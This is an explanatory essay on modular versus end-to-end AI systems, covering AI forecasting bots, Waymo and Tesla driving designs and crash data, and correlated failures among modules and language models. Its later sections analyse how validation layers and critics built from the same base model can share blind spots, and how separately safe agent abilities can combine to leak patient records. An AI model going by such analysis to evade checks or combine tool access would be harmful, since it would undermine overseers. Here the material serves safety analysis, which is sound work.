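The version that makes five searches at once is the closest to a pipeline, because the search stage gets no feedback from the reasoning. It did worse overall, but all the loss came from dataset questions, and its small gain on market questions was not statistically significant. On dataset questions it scored 51.9, well below the 59.8 that the same model scored without search or tools. Something in that version apparently made its research harmful, so a well-built pipeline might lose much less.

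The written summary is an interface between steps, and it improved both kinds of forecast. It causes no interface loss because the model can still read its full search history, whereas in agent teams a summary usually replaces the history. Murphy's result suggests that a defined format can help even when a single model does all the work.

None of these versions tests whether dividing a question into sub-questions helps. The closest evidence is a survey in Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which compared the features of 41 bots with their scores in spring 2026. Bots that researched sub-questions did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.24, but with so few bots the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.51. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation of the 33 features, at 0.42, and even that was not significant after correcting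 for the number of features tested. Developers who write sub-questions may also put more work into their bots.

Most of these forecasters divide a task among prompts to general models, so, like the agent teams, they gain nothing from separately trained specialists. The language models learned about elections and oil prices from large amounts of text before they were given any forecasting questions. This counts against the commenter's premise that such prediction stays short of data even for a general model. A few thousand questions with known outcomes would be far too few to train a forecaster from scratch, but they can be enough to adjust a model already trained on decades of news.

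On 5 September 2026 an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result is weak evidence about design, since one cup has few questions and luck affects the order of the top entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* in Telling the Future, whose author works with one of those start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

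### Prediction beyond the horizon

Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence improves forecasts less the further ahead they reach. For the near future, a sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin. Uncertainty grows with time, and at some point even the best forecaster can do no better than the simple rule, which takes only modest skill to apply. They call many real systems chaotic in the loose sense that small differences now lead to large differences later, but they don't claim that every such system meets the mathematical definition.

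The Brier score shows what follows for modular and monolithic systems. Suppose the chance of an event, given everything that anyone could know today, is b, and a forecaster answers p. The expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, and only the second depends on skill. Past the horizon, the most that anyone can know is how often such events happen. If they happen 30 per cent of the time, anyone who looks up that figure and gives it as the forecast scores 0.21 on average, and no system can do better. Scarce data may give modules their largest advantage at fairly long range, as the commenter argued, but they can have none at very long range. On the invented learning curves used earlier for the break-even point, both systems would level off at the same error.

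It is hard to know how far ahead prediction is possible, and the limit depends on what one wants to predict. The weather on a particular day becomes essentially random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times, yet anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, the average temperature in Simon's building can stay predictable when the details do not. The 15-day limit is also disputed. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports skilful GraphCast forecasts more than 30 days ahead, obtained by adjusting the starting conditions. The adjustments relied on the weather that followed, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. If the adjusted conditions were closer to the truth, better observations could extend the limit, but some of the adjustments only compensated for GraphCast's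 errors.

Skilled human forecasters can also predict further ahead. Hindustan Times cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to long-term decisions, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. In Swedish army tests, however, the future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors 1.2, although company heads make longer-term decisions. But companies may choose leaders for other qualities, and the scores don't measure how much better a cleverer leader would have predicted.

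They also give a reason why long-range skill is hard to train. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting the reward falls exponentially with H. With 1,000 steps and a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each, the chance of reward is about 43 in a million, essentially the same as Tempus's chance of finishing a watch. Rewarding intermediate results would help, as stable groups of parts helped Hora, if somebody can tell early on which intermediate results are good.

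There is little outcome data for AI forecasts that look a year ahead. The seasonal cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The best record comes from an annual contest run by Metaculus and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Questions suggested for its 2027 edition must have answers by the end of the year, so forecasts can reach up to about a year ahead. In the 2025 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, GreeneiBot2 came 9th out of 2,975 entrants, most of them human. One of Metaculus's simple bots, using OpenAI's o1 model, came 11th, only two places behind the more elaborate GreeneiBot2.

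For longer periods, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one study of forecasts over 25 years, which covers only humans. Companies already sell AI forecasts at this range. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system sent out three subagents to do research, then reasoned that a vaccine or other treatment would have to be developed, approved and widely adopted. It gave a 7 per cent chance, a forecast that nobody will be able to score for another 14 years.

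## Self-driving cars: separate components and end-to-end driving in use

Companies that build self-driving cars have far more data on their own task than developers of systems that forecast world events. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis drive millions of miles a week. Waymo has merged most of its small modules into larger models with end-to-end training, but it has deliberately kept some readable interfaces for safety, which suggests that scarce data is not the only reason to use modules.

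### From sensors to steering in stages

The usual component design resembles the three-module car described earlier, but adds a prediction stage before planning to estimate where other road users will go. Its detection stage, usually called perception, combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues write in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) that this design is still the most common, and that each stage consists of many smaller modules. Because the interfaces are fixed, engineers can check one module by itself and upgrade it without rechecking the whole system, as long as the module still meets its specification.

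Ullrich and colleagues illustrate interface loss with two roads that have about the same free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other passes a school that has just let out, with a school bus waiting on the left and parked cars on the right, so children may step out between them. A planner that receives only a map of free space would treat the two roads alike. Engineers could add nearby schools to the interface, but the planner would then also need data on holidays, and engineers would still have to allow for countless other situations.

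The boundary between prediction and planning causes a different problem, because other drivers react to what the car does. If the prediction module ignores the car's plan, the car tends to drive passively, fitting in around other drivers, whereas it drives more aggressively if the module accounts for the plan. Researchers are therefore linking the two modules in both directions. This makes checking each module separately less informative, because the two can reinforce each other's mistakes even when every value passed between them is permissible.

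### EMMA, a language model that drives

The industry often uses "end-to-end" both for monolithic driving systems and for modular ones whose parts are trained together. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, is close to monolithic. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that interfaces between modules, when experts design them for particular scenarios, may adapt badly to new ones. Waymo built the model by further training Gemini, a Google language model that also accepts images, on driving records.

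EMMA receives video from cameras all around the car, a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It writes out the car's next positions as coordinates, which other software converts into acceleration and turning. It doesn't need a detailed map. The only labels it needs for this task are the car's later positions, which any recorded drive supplies without human labelling.

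EMMA outperformed all earlier systems at planning on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and was competitive on Waymo's own public data. But it could not use lidar or radar, which limited its three-dimensional perception, and it needed more computation than conventional models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes EMMA as a research prototype that was not ready for commercial use.

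### How Waymo changed its design

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and at first used many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising green lights. It now calls that approach "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes impossible to maintain at scale. In Waymo (2024), the company's head of research, Drago Anguelov, still described a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) as an opportunity. By the end of 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described one in use, and Understanding AI concluded that a foundation model with end-to-end training controls the commercial fleet.

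The model has two components that take in sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a version of Gemini that reasons more slowly about unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the slower component can prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Both components send their output to a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

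These components pass one another *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training. Training can adjust all the components at once to correct errors in the final output. The model also produces a readable list of objects and map of the lanes. Waymo uses these outputs to check paths while the car is driving, run simulations, and provide feedback during training.

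The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A separate validation layer then checks every path the smaller model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Like a steering limiter, this layer could also check the output of a monolithic driving model. Because the layer is partly learned, people can't verify it just by reading a list of rules.

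Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo gave no figures from those trials. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

### Tesla, Wayve and Mobileye

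According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla switched its city driving to this approach in early 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. Tesla says a network trained on video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Wayve, a British company, has built its system around end-to-end learning from the start.

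Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, argues for a "compound system" that combines learned networks with other components and explicit rules. Its leaders, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, compare this to a language model that calls a calculator, since a network doesn't need to learn multiplication from examples. They also object that a network trained to imitate people will learn common mistakes, such as rolling through a stop sign, more readily than correct behaviour that is rare. This objection is about imitation, so it applies equally to a separately trained planner that learns by copying human drivers, and less to a monolithic network that learns by reinforcement in simulation.

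### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has the strongest evidence of any of these systems in use. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles with no driver at the wheel, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. At intersections, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer crashes with other vehicles that caused an injury (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

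Waymo's own updated figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with its estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
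| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A likely reason is that a car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over the one behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

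A study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provides a check from outside the company. They read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent.

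The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers different years and kinds of crash from the IIHS figure. Waymo also adjusts the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which can change the comparison substantially.

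Some differences in driving conditions remain. Nearly half of the miles in the IIHS study were driven without passengers, according to TechSpot, so there were fewer people in the car to injure. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers. Waymo's cars did not use freeways in the study period, whereas The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that freeways accounted for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Freeways typically have fewer crashes per mile, so including them makes human drivers look safer than they are on city streets and probably biases the comparison against Waymo.

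### Tesla's supervised and robotaxi records

Most of Tesla's automated driving takes place in customers' cars, where a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Its separate robotaxi service in Austin is much smaller. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors on board, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), so those early miles weren't driverless in the sense that Waymo's are. In March 2026, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) reported that only one car was operating without a monitor.

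*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis had one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles. Companies have to report many minor crashes, such as one in which a Tesla hit a fixed object at 9 miles an hour, so this rate isn't comparable with rates from police reports about human drivers. In the IIHS study, only 22 per cent of the reported crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. If the same share held for Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, which is close to the human rate. The share may be higher for Tesla, because a 2025 rule change removed some minor incidents from the reports. Three crashes are also too few to show whether the robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

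Tesla's own figure for supervised driving is one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, another of its driver-assistance systems, in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). That is more than a hundred times the distance per crash in the robotaxi estimate, but a driver was there to prevent crashes, and Tesla did not count every minor collision.

Tesla also publishes statistics that compare FSD with ordinary driving. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review them, and ten said that they amounted to misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026). A letter from two senators, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), lists some of the reported problems:

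- Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the software was active within the last five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.

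These objections show that Tesla's comparison overstates how safe FSD is, but they don't establish that supervised FSD is more dangerous than a person driving alone.

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a system to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades their view and to warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some other crashes, found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

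This looks like a *correlated failure*, in which several modules fail on the same case more often than they would if their failures were independent. The warning was supposed to help when visibility was too poor for the driving software, but poor visibility seems to have made the warning fail too. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's investigation continues, and Electrek reports a separate one into 58 incidents involving traffic violations, such as running red lights.

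### Why the records can't isolate the design

Waymo's lower crash rates don't show that its software design is better than Tesla's, because Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps, and operate only in selected cities. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, and customers use them almost anywhere, supervising the software themselves. Radar might have detected the vehicle that FSD missed in glare, whether the software was modular or monolithic. Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models with one or more kinds of sensor removed, the system's perception was much worse.

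Even taken alone, Waymo's record can't settle the question, because the company changed its software during that time. The IIHS data end in 2024, a year before Waymo described its foundation model as being in use. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show 82 per cent fewer. Comparing these results can't show whether the new design affected safety, because they use different human benchmarks and Waymo's total includes the earlier miles. Crash rates for each software version on the same streets would be more informative, but Waymo doesn't break down its public figures this way.

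Other companies release even less data for comparison. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others had not released their mileage. More recent crash counts for Tesla have the same problem. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* attributes a month with few or no reported crashes to a shrinking active fleet, and Tesla does not disclose how many robotaxis it operates.

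### Comparisons with the same sensors and data

Experiments can avoid these problems by changing the design while keeping the sensors and driving data fixed. Hwang and colleagues trained one version of EMMA to plan paths, detect objects and map lanes, and compared it with versions that each learned a single task. The combined model matched or outperformed the single-task versions on all three tasks. Learning to detect objects therefore helped the model plan, even though no interface forced its plans to depend on the detected objects. Wies and colleagues similarly found that intermediate labels can help a single network that learns every step.

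EMMA was also trained to explain its driving in four parts: a description of the scene, the coordinates of important objects, what those objects were doing, and a decision such as keeping to a low speed. This training improved its planning. Although EMMA is nearly monolithic, some of its training labels came from modules. Specialised perception and prediction models picked out the important objects, Gemini described them, and a simple algorithm worked out the decision from the path the car actually took, so no person wrote the explanations EMMA learned from.

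EMMA's planning did not differ significantly whether it wrote the explanation before or after the path. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a car could therefore write the path first and skip the explanation when time is short. The result also implies that most of the benefit comes from training on explanations, and that the path depends little on the explanation written for each scene. An engineer therefore can't assume that a sensible explanation caused the car's choice.

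Recorded drives are a limited test of a driving system. In an *open-loop* test, researchers compare the path the system proposes with the one the car originally took, while the surrounding traffic moves exactly as recorded. In a *closed-loop* test, the system's choices change what happens next, so a small error can grow. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop tests of EMMA would require realistic simulation of its sensors, which takes a lot of computation.

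Interfaces make closed-loop tests easier to run. A planner that takes in a list of objects can be trained and tested on simulated lists, without generating images. The public benchmark nuPlan works this way. In its 2023 competition, a planner that relied mainly on hand-written rules beat learned ones, although learned planners have since caught up. Because every entrant receives the same object information, the benchmark compares only planners. Measuring interface loss would require a closed-loop comparison between a planner given the object list and one given the raw images, using the same training drives and the same amount of computation.

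### Readable outputs beside embeddings

Waymo's move away from small modules fits the earlier prediction that interface loss matters more as data become plentiful, but does not measure that loss. The many small modules were also hard to maintain, and larger models let Waymo benefit from Gemini and other advances in language models.

The hybrid design reduces the trade-off between keeping information and having a readable interface. Embeddings can carry details that the object list leaves out, such as the pedestrian looking at her phone, while engineers and checking software can still read the list. But the planner no longer depends on the list alone, so a correct list does not guarantee a safe path.

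Suppose a cyclist is ahead. If the list includes her but the path would hit her, the validation layer can compare the two and reject the path. If the list omits her but the car avoids her anyway, engineers who review the drive can find the fault before it contributes to a crash. If she is missing from both the list and the embeddings, any checker that relies on the same model's outputs may accept a path that would hit her.

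A checker needs some information of its own to catch this last kind of fault. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but in its 2025 account the World Decoder produces both the paths and signals used to validate them. The layer may therefore miss some of the same things the driver misses. Waymo also uses a learned Critic to find bad driving in its records, and says that without one the driver would risk "grading its own homework". Yet it adapts the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. Waymo's lidar and radar provide evidence that the cameras miss, but its accounts of the system don't give the number of dangerous paths the validation layer blocks or lets through.

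## What tests of the parts prove about the whole

If a dangerous path can reach the steering only when the driving model proposes it and the validation layer fails to block it, an accident of this kind requires two failures. Testing each module separately can then, in principle, establish a much lower rate of such accidents than any practical test of the whole car could. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) make this argument mathematically in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, and it is the strongest available argument for separate testing. Their company, Mobileye, sells systems of this kind.

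### Multiplying small probabilities

Take an accident that happens only if T modules all fail on the same case. If the failures were independent, its probability would be the product of the separate failure probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for some dependence. They call a failure z₁ *c-approximately independent* of another failure z₂ if z₁ is at most c times as likely as usual once z₂ has happened:

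P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁).

If each failure is related in this way to the ones before it, the probability that all T failures occur is at most c^T times the product of their separate probabilities.

Engineers can estimate the separate probabilities by testing. When a module passes m random tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most 4·ln(1/δ)/m, except for a chance δ that the tests were unrepresentative. To bound the failure rates of T modules at once, engineers divide δ equally among them, and each bound becomes 4·ln(T/δ)/m. With three modules, δ = 0.05 and 16,400 failure-free tests per module, each module's failure rate is below about 10⁻³. If c is 1.1, the accident's probability is at most 1.1³ × 10⁻⁹, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

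Confirming that failure rate by testing the whole system would take about nine billion cases, according to the same formula that gives 16,400 tests for the modules. A hundred million cases would be too few to distinguish that rate from one twice as high, because a system with the higher rate would usually pass them all.

The result depends heavily on c. If c is 30, the bound rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 37,000 cases. This bound is looser than necessary, because the first failure can't depend on an earlier one and so needs no factor of c. Without that factor, the bound is 9 × 10⁻⁷, still more than 700 times the corresponding figure for c = 1.1. The 16,400 tests provide no evidence about c, because c describes what happens when a module fails and no module failed during the tests.

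Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support a low c with an example in which an accident happens only if the detector misses a vehicle and that vehicle is in a dangerous position. They argue that the detector is less likely to miss a dangerous vehicle than an average one, because a vehicle just ahead is close and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road. This is reasonable for distance but less so for fog, which hides a vehicle and also makes the car more likely to get too close to it.

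For the whole system, they add up the probabilities of every kind of accident the designers have listed, double the sum, and add a remainder, which is the probability that the system fails although every module worked. They take this remainder to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But it also covers cases where the planner correctly follows a correct list of objects that has no entry for the pedestrian's phone. Such failures can appear only in the complete system, so showing by experiment that they happen less than once in a billion cases again takes at least a billion tests. The reduction in tests applies to failures that engineers can trace to particular modules.

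### Backups and chains

A system whose modules back one another up fails only if all of them fail, but a chain fails if any step does. If each of twenty steps independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). For the chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

When components tend to fail on the same cases, a chain that needs every step to work is more reliable, but a set of backups that needs only one to work is less reliable. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 99 per cent of the time when all the steps fail on exactly the same cases, and 80 per cent of the time when no two ever fail on the same case. Three backups that fail on exactly the same cases are no better than one.

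Tests of the parts therefore provide more information about a chain than about a set of backups. If the final result is right whenever every step is right, the chain's failure rate is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, however those failures are correlated. Wies and colleagues used this bound for wrong intermediate results. Adding steps can only raise the bound, so it can never give the tiny probabilities that make the argument for backups attractive.

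### Programs written independently

Software engineers tried to build such backups long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

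Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of an anti-missile program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before all of them ran on the same million random cases. Individually the versions were very reliable: six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures are independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

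The published tables let readers calculate c for pairs of versions from different universities. In a million cases, version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 25 failed 97 times, so chance alone would produce about 0.2 joint failures. They failed together 94 times, which makes c about 420. At the failure rates in the earlier example, the bound is useless once c reaches 100, because it is then no lower than a single module's failure rate.

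Version 8 also failed together with version 25 on 94 cases. Since version 25 failed on only 97, all three must have failed together at least 91 times. If the versions failed independently, we would expect about 0.00007 such cases in a million. A majority vote among the three would not have helped in any of those 91 cases.

These are extreme examples. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected. For that pair c is only about 1.4, and the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would work reasonably well. A designer could not have predicted from anything about the two programmers which kind of pair they were.

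The programmers had made similar mistakes for similar reasons. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Several remembered only one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may tend to catch the mistakes that only one person makes and miss the shared ones.

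Knight and Leveson cautioned against generalising too far from their result, because the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the programmers had little professional experience, and one problem can't represent all software. They also wrote that voting may still be worthwhile, though less so than theory predicts. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

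Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

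Voting still helped a good deal. A single version failed on 387 cases on average, and a team of three on 131. Of the 17,296 possible teams, 11,844 never failed, and Ron and colleagues call their study the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But it follows from their figures that the other 5,452 teams failed on an average of about 416 cases each, nearly all of the 429 cases on which two or more versions failed together. Voting removed the failures unique to one version but almost none of the shared ones. If the versions had failed independently, the average team of three would have failed on fewer than one case in a million.

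Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity played no part in the shared failures in their own experiment. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification would help more than adding a fourth version.

### Shared errors among language models

A majority vote among AI-written programs adds more reliability when the programs come from different models than when one model writes them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. They calculated how much reliability a majority vote would add if the programs failed independently, then measured how much it actually added. Votes among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the calculated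 gain, and votes among five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

Models from different companies still make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. A voting system suffers both when models get the same question wrong, which c measures, and when they give the same wrong answer to it, which this study measured.

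Two of these 71 models agreed on 99.9 per cent of their joint errors although they came from different companies and had no publicly stated connection, so a buyer can't judge independence from the names on the products. In a second collection of 349 models, those from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did those with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Improving a model may first remove the errors peculiar to it, which is similar to what Knight and Leveson suggested about testing.

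Pooling answers from several models can be less accurate than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. Weak models can make a majority vote less accurate even when their errors are uncorrelated, but here the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

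Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts with equal error variance reduces the variance by about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters face the same surprises, but earlier research typically puts the correlation of their errors between 0.1 and 0.3.

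Designers may be able to choose models whose failures overlap less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how far a compression program could shorten one model's text by using patterns from another's. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where zero means chance, shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. A similarity measure based on meaning showed almost no difference. Choosing models with different text patterns might therefore halve the shared failures above chance, but even the least similar pairs still failed together more often than chance.

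### Modules built on one base model

Adapting one large model to several jobs is cheaper than training several models, so the planner, critic and checker in a modular system may well have started as the same network and share its weaknesses, as the copies in an agent team do. All the experiments above compare models doing the same job. Modules with different jobs might fail on the same inputs less often, since a scene that is hard to perceive may be easy to plan for. But a checker often needs the information that the module it checks has missed.

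Even a small shared weakness can make joint failures far more common than they would be if modules failed independently. Suppose that each of three modules fails once in 1,000 cases, and that one failure in ten comes from a gap in the base model that makes all three fail together. The joint failure rate is then about 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the 10⁻⁹ expected under independence. If engineers fix every failure that isn't due to the gap, each module fails a tenth as often, but the joint rate hardly changes. For any two of the modules, c, the ratio of the actual joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence, rises from about 100 to 10,000. A value of c measured before the fixes would therefore be about 100 times too low afterwards.

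Measuring c on the finished modules becomes impossible as they improve, because they fail together too rarely for a test to measure how often. Two modules that each fail once in 1,000 cases, with c = 30, fail together about once in 33,000 cases, which a large test can detect. Two modules that each fail once in a million cases, with c = 1.1, fail together about once in 900 billion. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached this conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They wrote that experiments cannot justify assuming that extremely reliable programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

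The remaining argument rests on how the modules work. Radar does not depend on daylight, so glare that blinds a camera need not affect it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had this kind of pair in mind, and the difference between the sensors is a much better reason to expect a low c than two networks having different names. The argument still does not cover a fault in software that handles both signals. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA examined, poor visibility also seems to have kept the warning about poor visibility from working.

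### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

In every accident described so far, a module did its own job badly. A system can also do harm when no module has failed, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in a few lines.

Let u₁ be the ability to read patients' records, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the hospital, and f the forbidden outcome, a leak of the records. Suppose the only rule is that a system with both u₁ and u₂ can cause f.

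1. An agent with only u₁ can't use the rule, so it can't reach f.
2. An agent with only u₂ can't use the rule either, so it can't reach f.
3. If the two agents can use each other's abilities, the combined system has both, the rule applies, and it can reach f.

Two sets of abilities can therefore each be safe alone but unsafe when combined. This cannot happen if every rule has a single precondition, because one of the two sets can then already reach anything the combined set can. Spera acknowledges that logicians knew of this kind of result, and that security researchers have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. His contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents with tools.

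The proof shows that tests of the parts can miss such a danger completely, but it does not show how often such a danger exists. Spera looked for the precondition in 900 records of AI systems using several tools. He found that 42.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8) contained a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed two or more earlier results together. Most of these were harmless. In his example, a system booking a trip needs both a price and a visa check before it can buy the flight. The figure therefore measures how often abilities combine, not how many combinations are dangerous.

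The figure is also provisional. In the larger of the two collections, which has 500 of the records, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of them. One team processed both collections, and results from two others are still pending. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods in his paper, so he has a commercial interest in the problem being common.

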